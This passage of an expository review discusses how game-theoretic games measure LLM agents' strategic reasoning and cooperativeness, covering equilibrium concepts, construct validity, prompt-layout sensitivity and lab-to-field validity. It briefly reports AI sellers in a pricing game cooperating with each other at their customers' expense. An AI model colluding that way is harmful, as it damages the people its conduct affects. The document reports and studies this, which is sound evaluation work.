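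Foster also asked the models to choose each action with a given probability. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned almost always chose the likelier action. When Foster gave them a tool that returns random numbers, all six came close to the target. In the game itself, the tool helped only the models that chose to use it. An opponent could still gain an estimated 4–14% over the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but had no detectable advantage against Haiku or Luna. The equilibrium was useful here because it let Foster distinguish models that can't randomise from models that don't recognise the need to.

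### Quantal response equilibrium

If people and models depart from equilibrium in regular ways, a tester might do better to compare agents with a theory that allows for mistakes. The leading one is quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced. Players in it choose better actions more often, but not always, and each player allows for the others' mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing action a is

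P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′))

where U(a) is the average payoff of a, given how the others play, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The parameter λ measures how sharply a player responds to payoffs. When λ is 0, every action is equally likely. As it grows, choices approach best responses, and the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating costs a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability p, the average cost is 1 + p. Both players have the same p, so it must satisfy

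p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + p)))

With λ = 1, each cooperates about 23% of the time, and with λ = 3 about 4%.

The theory also helps explain how the students played matching pennies. With a 320-cent prize and λ = 0.05, it predicts that Row chooses Top about 82% of the time and Column chooses Left about 22% of the time. The students' figures were 96% and 16%, so the fit isn't perfect, but the theory is right that Row favours Top.

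This flexibility makes the theory harder to test. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, acknowledge that it can fit any cooperation rate below 50% in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) had argued that its most general form can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if errors are allowed to differ systematically between actions. Under the usual assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed, the theory rules out a good deal of behaviour, such as a cooperation rate above 50% in that game.

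One obstacle to using λ as a score for rationality, with a higher number for a more rational model, is that its size depends on the units of the payoffs it multiplies. The λ of 0.05 above is for payoffs in cents. If the tester had written the same prizes in dollars, the same behaviour would have given a λ of 5. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying λ by the typical difference between payoffs.

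The other obstacle is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The model gives each possible word a score and chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature), which has the same form as the formula above. A model that responds weakly to payoffs at a low temperature can therefore look like one that responds strongly at a high temperature. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a single model had to guess which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. With only the temperature changed, the fitted λ was infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.

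Even at a fixed temperature, a fitted λ may be of little use. Goeree and colleagues see no general reason why a value that fits one experiment should fit another with different subjects and payments. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a single bluffing rate for each LLM predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model tested. A tester who wants to predict what an LLM will do may be better off counting how often it makes each choice.

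### One sentence in the prompt

The solution of a game also depends on what the players know, and a tester can change that without touching the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads to defection in every round. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability δ that the game continues. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

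3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round, and 1 in every later one because the other will never cooperate again:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The comparison is the same in every round, so waiting to defect later doesn't help. Once someone has defected, defecting for ever is a best response to an opponent who does the same, so the threat is believable.

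With δ = 0.4, defecting earns 5.67 points on average and cooperating earns 5. At δ = 0.5, both choices earn 6, and at δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. A game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and two players can cooperate throughout it in equilibrium, with an expected 30 points each. If both know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, they each earn 10 in equilibrium.

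One sentence in the prompt specifies whether a game has a fixed number of rounds or a continuation probability. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes sessions of both kinds. If the prompt leaves that sentence out, as in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's program, the tester can't say which solution applies.

Constant cooperation and constant defection are only two of a great many equilibria when the end of the game is uncertain. Suitable average payoffs must be achievable through some pattern of moves, and must give each player more than 1, the payoff the others can hold a player down to in this game. By the folk theorem, each set of payoffs that meets these conditions is the result of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough, or the game is likely enough to go on.

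Some of these equilibria look very unfair. Suppose A and B cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Over many rounds, A averages 4 points per round and B averages 1.5. With δ = 0.9, B does better by following the pattern than by departing from it, so the pattern is an equilibrium. If an agent in B's position keeps cooperating with a partner who defects every other round, the tester can't call that a mistake from the theory alone. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves an approximate version of the theorem for language models that make choices on behalf of many clients, so the problem remains when the players are AI agents.

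Models don't always respond to these distinctions. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed with the probability of another round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, on a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot. The models gave more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but they kept giving in a round explicitly marked as the last. Teo concludes that the models recall how people usually play each kind of game rather than working out the consequences of the rules. If so, a model can give the correct answer to a famous game without having solved it.

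Other small changes can restore cooperation even when everyone knows which round is last. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) has players put down money that they get back only if nobody breaks the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma here, defecting in the last round gains 2 points, so a deposit of 3 is enough to remove the incentive. The argument for defecting earlier depends on players defecting in the last round, so it no longer applies.

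Players may also be able to read each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that played for them and could read each other's code. A program could cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 a round, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

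Theorists don't fully agree on what counts as a solution either. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an equilibrium in which players decide how reliably to follow a rule such as grim trigger over the whole game, and don't reconsider it each round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation meets this definition whenever the game lasts at least three rounds, even if everyone knows when it will end. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds would therefore be correct under this definition but wrong under the standard one. The proposal is new, though, and a tester would need a good reason to prefer it.

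### Playing against a copy

An agent may also know who its opponent is. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw and colleagues told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once and could not communicate, and each was told to maximise its own reward. The researchers scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. Among the equilibria where both players use the same strategy, the one with the lowest joint payoff scored 0.

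Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86–1.00 in four, but only 0.47–0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

Some results in which two copies of an agent outscore the equilibrium are less impressive than they sound, because the copies have found a better equilibrium than the one the researchers used as a baseline. In one example, two players each choose A or B and get nothing unless they match. They earn 3 and 2 if both choose A. In the mixed equilibrium, they earn only 1.2 each on average, because they often fail to match. Two copies that both choose A do much better than that, but both choosing A is also an equilibrium.

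In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent earn 3 each if both cooperate, but 1 each at the game's only equilibrium, where both defect. According to an old argument for cooperating, a copy that must reason as the player does will make the same choice, so these are the only possible results, and cooperating is better. The standard reply is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. These copies also don't have to choose alike, because the software samples each one's answer separately. Anyone writing an answer key for this game would have to settle a dispute about rational choice that philosophers have not settled.

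Thinking alike can also lower scores. In games where both players gain by choosing different actions, several of the open models scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same one. Most of these models could beat the baseline in games that reward matching, so a single average for coordination would hide the difference between the two kinds of game.

### When designers don't want the equilibrium

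Even when the equilibrium is unique and everyone understands the game, an agent's developers may not want the agent to play it. For example, equilibrium play can destroy a shared fishery, and few people would deploy an agent that did that.

More cooperation is not always better. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game cooperated well with one another at their customers' expense. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and that one negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference when it could get a better deal. They think cooperation between agents should come from incentives that benefit both sides. On that view, an agent's behaviour can't be scored by how closely it matches the equilibrium or by how often it cooperates.

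*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the largest study of the subject, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, for a stated total of 51,906 trials. The models scored similarly on coordination and on strategic depth, which measures how many steps of reasoning about others a player uses. The standard deviation was 6% of the average for coordination and 11% for depth. But cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

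The models also differed in what they did at the end. In the cooperation games that lasted ten rounds, the prompt said so, and Affonso sorts the models into three types by how they responded:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% for nine rounds and then dropped to zero.
- GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout.

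People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.

Judged by backward induction, GPT-5 Nano comes closest to correct play. But in the earlier ten-round example against tit-for-tat, constant defection earned only 14 points. An agent that defects only in the last round, much like Gemini 3 Pro, would earn 32, the highest possible score against tit-for-tat. Someone choosing an agent for a long business relationship might prefer one that always cooperates, which would give up 2 points but wouldn't cheat its partner at the end.

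The overall cooperation rates are hard to compare because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, and only once in each combination. GPT-5 Nano was among 16 mostly cheaper models that also played one another. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on how often the programs defected. GPT-5 Nano's corresponding rates were 2.1% and 1.0%, so its overall rate would probably have been low against any opponent. The trial counts Affonso gives for the two parts of the study, 54,560 and about 3,300, don't add up to the stated total.

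The agreement on competitive skill may be partly an illusion. Affonso reports that the models come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. He shuffled the options in each round, which is good practice, but a model that always picks the first option will then appear to choose each action half the time. Foster found this habit in newer models when the payoffs were symmetric. Their overall rates were close to 50%, but hardly any of them were mixing.

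The newest models in Affonso's study are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study predates GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Gemini 3.5 and 3.8. Results for earlier versions suggest that the behaviour of these later models would be hard to predict. Cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

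### Which games have an answer key

A tester can defend a standard of correct behaviour in two kinds of game. One is the two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium play guarantees a player the highest worst-case expected payoff.

Changing a single payoff can remove that guarantee. When Goeree and Holt raised Row's prize to 320 cents, matching pennies stopped being zero-sum. A row player who tosses a fair coin, as the equilibrium requires, averages only 60 cents if Column always chooses Right. A row player who chooses Top one time in eight averages 75 cents whatever Column does, the same as in equilibrium. In this version, the equilibrium strategy is neither the safest nor the one that earned most against real students, so it is hard to see why an agent should be marked down for departing from it.

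The other kind is a game with a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other players do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 60 should bid 60. Bidding 70 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 50 only loses the bidder auctions it could have won for less than 60. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is also of this kind if the tester has told the agent to earn as many points as possible and hasn't told it that it faces a copy of itself. Defecting is then correct, but only in a test of competence.

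A tester can also create a correct answer by fixing the opponent's strategy and telling the agent what it is, as in the ten rounds against tit-for-tat. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the right claim against a program that always claims 280 is 279. These tests are probably the most useful for an agent that will deal with people or other imperfect agents, because they reward adapting to the other player.

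In repeated dilemmas with no fixed end, coordination games and most bargaining, the results describe an agent's disposition. It can still be useful to know that one model forgives a defection 4.5% of the time and another almost never does. But a tester who reports such a figure should also report the opponents, the exact prompt and what the agent knew about the length of the game, because changing any of these may change the figure considerably.

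## Does a game measure the trait it is named for?

A cooperation rate is a count of moves that anyone can check without a theory, but it can't show by itself that a model has a cooperative trait. Readers who learn that a model cooperated in 71.5% of its rounds, as one did in Affonso's 38 games, will probably still conclude that it is cooperative and expect it to cooperate under other rules and when the game is described in other words. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty inferring traits from tests of anxiety and intelligence, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

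### Two traits and two methods

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but one who says the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The psychologist looks for facts that the two explanations predict differently. Ambition should go with certain career plans, and anxiety with seeming tense to one's friends. If the scores are related to tenseness but not to career plans, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

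Cronbach and Meehl use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that people's test answers reflect but nobody observes directly. They suggest several ways to check whether a test measures its construct. A researcher can watch people take the test. If students lose marks in a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't mean they are bad at mathematics. The researcher can also change the instructions. If scores differ widely between "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", they are poor evidence of how a person typically behaves. And if coaching raises children's scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellect.

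Agreement between two tests can also mislead, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The children may have given classmates they liked high marks for everything. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

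Campbell and Fiske therefore want researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even ones that share a method (discriminant validity). An early test of "social intelligence" badly failed the second requirement. Three of its parts had correlations of 0.23–0.31 with one another, but 0.31–0.48 with parts of a general intelligence test that used similar tasks. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

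A game may not measure the trait it is named for. Suppose that models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also bluff less in a card game. They may be generally cooperative, or they may process the payoff rules of both games in a similar way. To tell which, a tester needs a task with no payoff rules in the prompt, such as sharing time on a busy computer.

Model size makes it harder to tell whether a game measures the trait it is named for. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the underlying abilities researchers extract statistically from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Larger models do better at most things, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests have nothing specific in common.

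The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* used an auction to try to rule this out. Auction results had almost no correlation with results from the other games (0.09–0.14), which seemed to show that those games measured more than general strategic skill. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun later could not reproduce these figures. They found correlations of 0.34–0.43 in absolute value, none statistically significant with only six models, and withdrew the claim.

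### What benchmark designers usually check

Most designers of AI benchmarks do less than this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published outside the conferences.

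Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the trait, measure its parts separately, and check that unrelated skills, such as producing the required output format, don't affect the score. They should analyse models' errors, use statistics to compare models, and look for test material in the training data. If they reuse an older test, they should report what they changed. They should also explain why the task represents the trait.

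The remaining recommendation is to choose test items that represent the whole range of possible items. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators. It uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good result is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Studies of the prisoner's dilemma sample even more narrowly, because so many use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

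### Famous games

A model that has read thousands of accounts of the prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer without looking at the payoffs. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against this explanation for repeated games. The models in its tournaments faced situations that can't have come up in earlier ones, especially when they played one another. Different models also had distinct styles, and their written reasons showed them adapting to opponents. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model can respond to a new series of moves with an old rule such as tit-for-tat, its style may come from its training, and its written reasons may not be what produced the move.

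Researchers can learn more by changing a game so that a model relying on memory would answer differently from one that calculates. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the prisoner's dilemma in stages. When the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, regardless of the story or the payoffs. When the labels were changed to "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture of the two.

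One model with 8 billion parameters cooperated only 2% of the time in the game, but 100% of the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. The low rate had looked like evidence that the model understood the game, but it had apparently matched the prompt to a famous game and reproduced the expected play. Each condition had only a handful of runs, though a change from 2% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

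Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, similarly altered the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. In the standard game, both get nothing if the responder rejects, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer. People, however, often reject low ones. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so one who cares only about points should reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

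At first the same model played both roles. If it always offered itself half, it never faced an offer for which the memorized response differed from the one the payoffs required. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave the responders a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Only one of the 12 models, the only one with reasoning training, switched from rejecting to accepting where the payoffs required. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. These were open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, although the fixed schedule would work just as well on those.

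Another option is to invent games that no model can have seen. *GENSTRAT* uses a program to generate betting games from random combinations of rules. In one, players can risk losing a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and kings count against the player who holds them. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games.

The strong models did well in games with no well-known solution to recall. In the 27 solved games, the five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action in 99.1% of its decisions. The ranking of the models did not change with a game's similarity to two well-known forms of poker, as it should have if the models relied on memories of poker.

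GENSTRAT also provides some of the evidence that Campbell and Fiske wanted. The researchers built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and ten models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on the betting games (a correlation of 0.95). General ability doesn't explain this agreement, since the correlation was still 0.90 after controlling for each model's position on a general leaderboard, although with ten models the true figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.00.

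This is good evidence that the betting games measure something like strategic skill. But the same software generated all the games and wrote their rules, so the methods are less independent than Campbell and Fiske would like. Using new games also doesn't rule out that models apply general lessons from the writing about strategy in their training data. The researchers don't want to rule this out, since people who play a new card game well also apply general lessons they have learned.

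The evidence is much less encouraging for cooperation. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) suggests one practical improvement. It labels each test game by whether a familiar strategy is the best one, so that researchers can score the two groups separately. A model that does well only when the familiar strategy is best is probably recalling it.

### The wording

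Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play their bluffing game, Strategic Claim, against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the game. The original described claims, challenges and bluffs, another used formal academic language, and the third gave only the payoffs. The table shows how often each model bluffed when its secret value was 3 or less.

| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
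|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.079 | 0.588 |
| Formal | 0.674 | 0.589 |
| Bare payoffs | 0.650 | 0.577 |

With the original description, GPT-4o-mini looks remarkably honest and Claude Haiku looks like a habitual bluffer. With either of the other descriptions, the two models bluff about equally often. The equilibrium bluffing rate is 2/3, so GPT-4o-mini would also look far from equilibrium with the original description and close to it with the others.

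Each figure comes from only ten games, or about 100 relevant moves. That is enough to show that GPT-4o-mini's rate changed, but not why. Only the original description used the word "bluff" and gave an example of how to do it, which may have made the model less likely to bluff. The new descriptions also displayed the range of permitted claims in every round, starting from the player's own value, which made the room for exaggeration easier to see. Pechon-Elkins and Chun would have had to vary these features separately to know which one mattered.

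In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the layout of the prompt can change how often a model cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, told each player in plain prose, bullet points or a table that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. Over ten rounds, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet points. The researchers ran each version 30 times, and the margin of error for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points.

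Layout also had a very large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (up to 77.7 points), a moderate one on Gemini 2.5 Flash (36.0) and a small one on DeepSeek V3.2 (7.7). Changing the story around the game moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 19.3 points, less than bullet points did. Changing how the prompt displayed past moves shifted it by at most 6.2.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), contains an even clearer case. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 is the largest difference possible. In nearly every round, the model must have defected with the table and cooperated with the prose.

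Ye and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity grows when models play each other. Switching the prompt from prose to bullet points moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed programs and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew by 46.2 points for Claude Haiku and 28.7 for Gemini, but it shrank by 8.8 for DeepSeek. Retaliation is one likely reason for the growth. A program that always cooperates will keep cooperating after a defection, but a copy may defect in return, and both can then keep defecting for the rest of the game. A tester who checks a prompt only against fixed programs may therefore greatly underestimate how much the wording matters.

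Most changes of layout don't alter an agent's behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information itself, for example by giving the agents selfish personalities, did so in 56 of 111. But listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, and a tester can't know in advance which model will react to which change.

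The order of a list can also make models look better at coordinating than they are. Bin Tareaf had 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to settle on a common name from a list of ten. The agents did agree, seemingly without negotiating, but mostly because they all saw the names in the same order and tended to favour the same ones. When each agent got its own random order, seven of the eight models could still agree, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

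### A missing skill

A model can also score low because it lacks a skill that the test requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, it may play predictably because it can't randomise or, as in some of Foster's tests, because it fails to recognise that it should.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated the two with a horse-racing game. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns its player a point. It is an equilibrium for both players to use their horses in random order. Against an opponent who does this, no order is better than any other, because each of the player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's.

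In every round, the software suggested a randomly chosen horse from those the model had left, so a model could play unpredictably just by accepting. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly kept to their own plans even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, so producing random moves was clearly not their only problem. The three stronger models accepted far more often when they got this hint and faced one another, but they went back to definite plans against the weaker models, whose habits they could exploit.

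The experiment is small, with ten tournaments per pair of models, and the models date from early 2025. A model that accepts the suggestions after reading the hint may be following the prompt without understanding why random play is wise. Yang's measure counts only accepted suggestions as randomising, so a model that was unpredictable in another way would score badly.

GENSTRAT separates two other skills, working out what an opponent is doing and responding to it. Models played against programs, with and without a full description of the program's strategy. In five solved games, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description (slightly above 1 by chance) and 0.81 without it, so it lost points mainly because it didn't know its opponent's strategy. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both times, so it apparently couldn't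 use the description, although the margins of error for its scores are wide. A single score against unknown opponents would have mixed these two weaknesses.

### Is there a trait apart from the wording?

Supporters of fixture games can point out that researchers found most of these faults because the payoffs were fixed. Ye and colleagues chose the prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason. If cooperation falls by 75 points while the rules and payoffs stay the same, the model can't be responding to better reasons for defecting. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs, anyone could work out how behaviour should change.

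Researchers can detect sensitivity to prompt format without fixed payoffs. Ye and colleagues also ran a simulated social network of 100 agents and described the agents' personalities in either prose or bullet points. GPT-5.2 agents almost always took the same type of action in both versions, such as replying or staying silent, but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. The result showed that the layout mattered, but not which choice of targets was better, because nothing in the network made one correct.

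Critics can fairly reply that knowing the wording changes the score doesn't help a tester find a score independent of wording. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with prose prompts and 23% with bullet-point prompts, and neither layout is more natural. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the mix of prompts. The average would be about 61% with equal numbers of each, and about 91% with nine prose prompts for every bullet-point one. GPT-5.2 may have no general level of cooperativeness for a test to measure.

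Cronbach and Meehl's account of a construct allows for narrower traits, because in their view having a trait means behaving in a certain way in a certain situation with some probability. "Cooperates when the instructions are in prose" would qualify, but it is hardly worth measuring. They also say that a researcher who keeps getting negative results can't go on claiming that the test measures the trait.

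Some changes of wording should affect a sensible agent. If the prompt calls one option "exploiting", the agent learns something about how other people see that option, and a considerate agent might then avoid it. Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that matter to the claim under test from those that don't. Sensitivity to a moral description may limit where a claim about cooperativeness applies, while sensitivity to bullet points suggests that the results reflect how the prompt is formatted rather than how cooperative the agent is.

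The critics' answer is stronger for some models than for others, since DeepSeek V3.2 hardly reacted to layout. But a tester can't assume that a model that is stable in one game will be stable in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at almost exactly the same rate under three descriptions of Strategic Claim, yet its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma changed by as much as 77.7 points with the layout.

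### Earning the name "cooperativeness"

A tester who wants to publish results from the prisoner's dilemma as a score for cooperativeness needs to define the trait, for example as willingness to give up points to raise the players' total. The prompt has to leave the agent's aims open, so that an agent that defects isn't simply following instructions. To rule out confusion about the game, the tester should first check that the agent can state how many points each player gets from each pair of moves and can find the best response to a few known programs.

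The tester should then change the payoffs. A cooperative agent should cooperate more often if cooperation becomes the best move for everyone, and stop if cooperation starts to lower the total payoff. Labeling the move that lowers the total "cooperate" would be especially useful, because an agent that still chooses it is responding to the word rather than to the payoffs.

The score also has to stay within a preset margin when the tester changes details that shouldn't matter. Five layouts, two orders of the options and three pairs of labels make 30 combinations. Playing 30 games of each would take 900 games and cost about $40 at the average price per game in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study. Newer and larger models would cost more, but a small laboratory could still afford the test.

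The second method that Campbell and Fiske require is harder to provide. The tester could give the same agents a limited supply of computer time to share, without showing them a payoff table, and also measure a different trait, such as honesty, in both a game and an ordinary task. If the game measures cooperation, agents that cooperate in it should also share the computer time, and this correlation should be stronger than the one between cooperation and honesty within games. It should also remain when the tester compares models of similar general ability. These comparisons require results from far more than four or six models.

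Even then, the tester would have an estimate of how much of the score reflects cooperativeness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Suppose the game score correlates 0.60 with sharing the computer and 0.40 with a test of how literally models follow instructions. By the method that Cronbach and Meehl use for a test of creativity, at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation reflects cooperativeness and at least 0.40² = 16% reflects something else, so the true share for cooperativeness is between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call such limits tentative, since the sharing task may itself depend partly on following instructions.

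In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that robustness checks demand too much by matching the amount of checking to the strength of the claim. A tester who has run only one version of the game can still publish the result under a plainer name, such as "cooperation over ten rounds against a copy, with instructions in prose".

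## Do people behave in life as they do in laboratory games?

Even a well-made test of cooperativeness does little to help someone choose an agent unless agents that cooperate in the test also cooperate elsewhere. Economists have argued for years about whether people who cooperate in laboratory games also cooperate outside them. Most of their evidence concerns social preferences (how much people care about fairness and what others receive), which they usually measure with four games.

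| Game | Rules | What people typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player splits a sum with another, who has no say | More than 60% give something, and the average gift is about 20% |
| Ultimatum | One player proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other rejects it | Most offer 25–50%, and responders often reject less than 20% |
| Trust | The first player sends money, which grows on the way, and the second decides how much to return | First players send about half of what they have |
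| Public goods | Each player pays into a shared fund, which grows and pays out equally to all | In a single round, players pay in about half |

A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of everyone else, would give nothing in three of these games and offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game. Most people are more generous, and many economists concluded from this that generosity and fairness also matter a good deal outside the laboratory.

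### Why a laboratory might change behaviour

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) doubt that these games show how strong people's social preferences are elsewhere, though they don't deny that people have them. They list five influences besides money on what people do in an experiment: moral concerns, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Experimenters also restrict what people can do. In the standard dictator game, for example, a player can give money but can't take any, and people give differently when they can do both.

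Laboratory subjects know that a researcher is recording every choice, which rarely happens in ordinary life. They also tend to be helpful, and will do almost anything a respectable researcher asks if told it is an experiment. Because of such effects, medical researchers often don't tell the staff giving out a drug which patients are getting a placebo.

Levitt and List express their argument as a formula in which a person's satisfaction with an action has a moral part and a money part:

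U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of any social norm against the action, and s the amount of scrutiny. If people frown on the most profitable action, more scrutiny pushes a person further away from it.

For illustration, suppose that someone splitting £10 feels a moral cost of (k/2)(5 − g)² for giving £g instead of an equal share, where k rises with scrutiny. The person keeps 10 − g, and so chooses g to maximise

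(10 − g) − (k/2)(5 − g)²

The person's best choice is to give g = 5 − 1/k pounds. If k is 0.5 in the laboratory, the person gives £3. If k is 0.25 when nobody is watching, the same person gives £1. A researcher who treated the laboratory gift as a measure of generosity would expect £3 when nobody is watching, which is three times the actual gift.

When a choice has no moral side, such as choosing between two investment funds, the moral term drops out of the formula. The argument about scrutiny therefore applies much more to the prisoner's dilemma, when used as a test of character, than to matching pennies. Levitt and List also accept that a researcher who wants a clean first test of a general theory may not need a result that carries over to other settings.

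### What the two sides agree on

Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011) that the five factors change behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can adjust most of them when they need to. He saw no evidence that an experiment designed to resemble a particular setting fails to predict what happens there. Kessler and Vesterlund summarise the exchange in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015).

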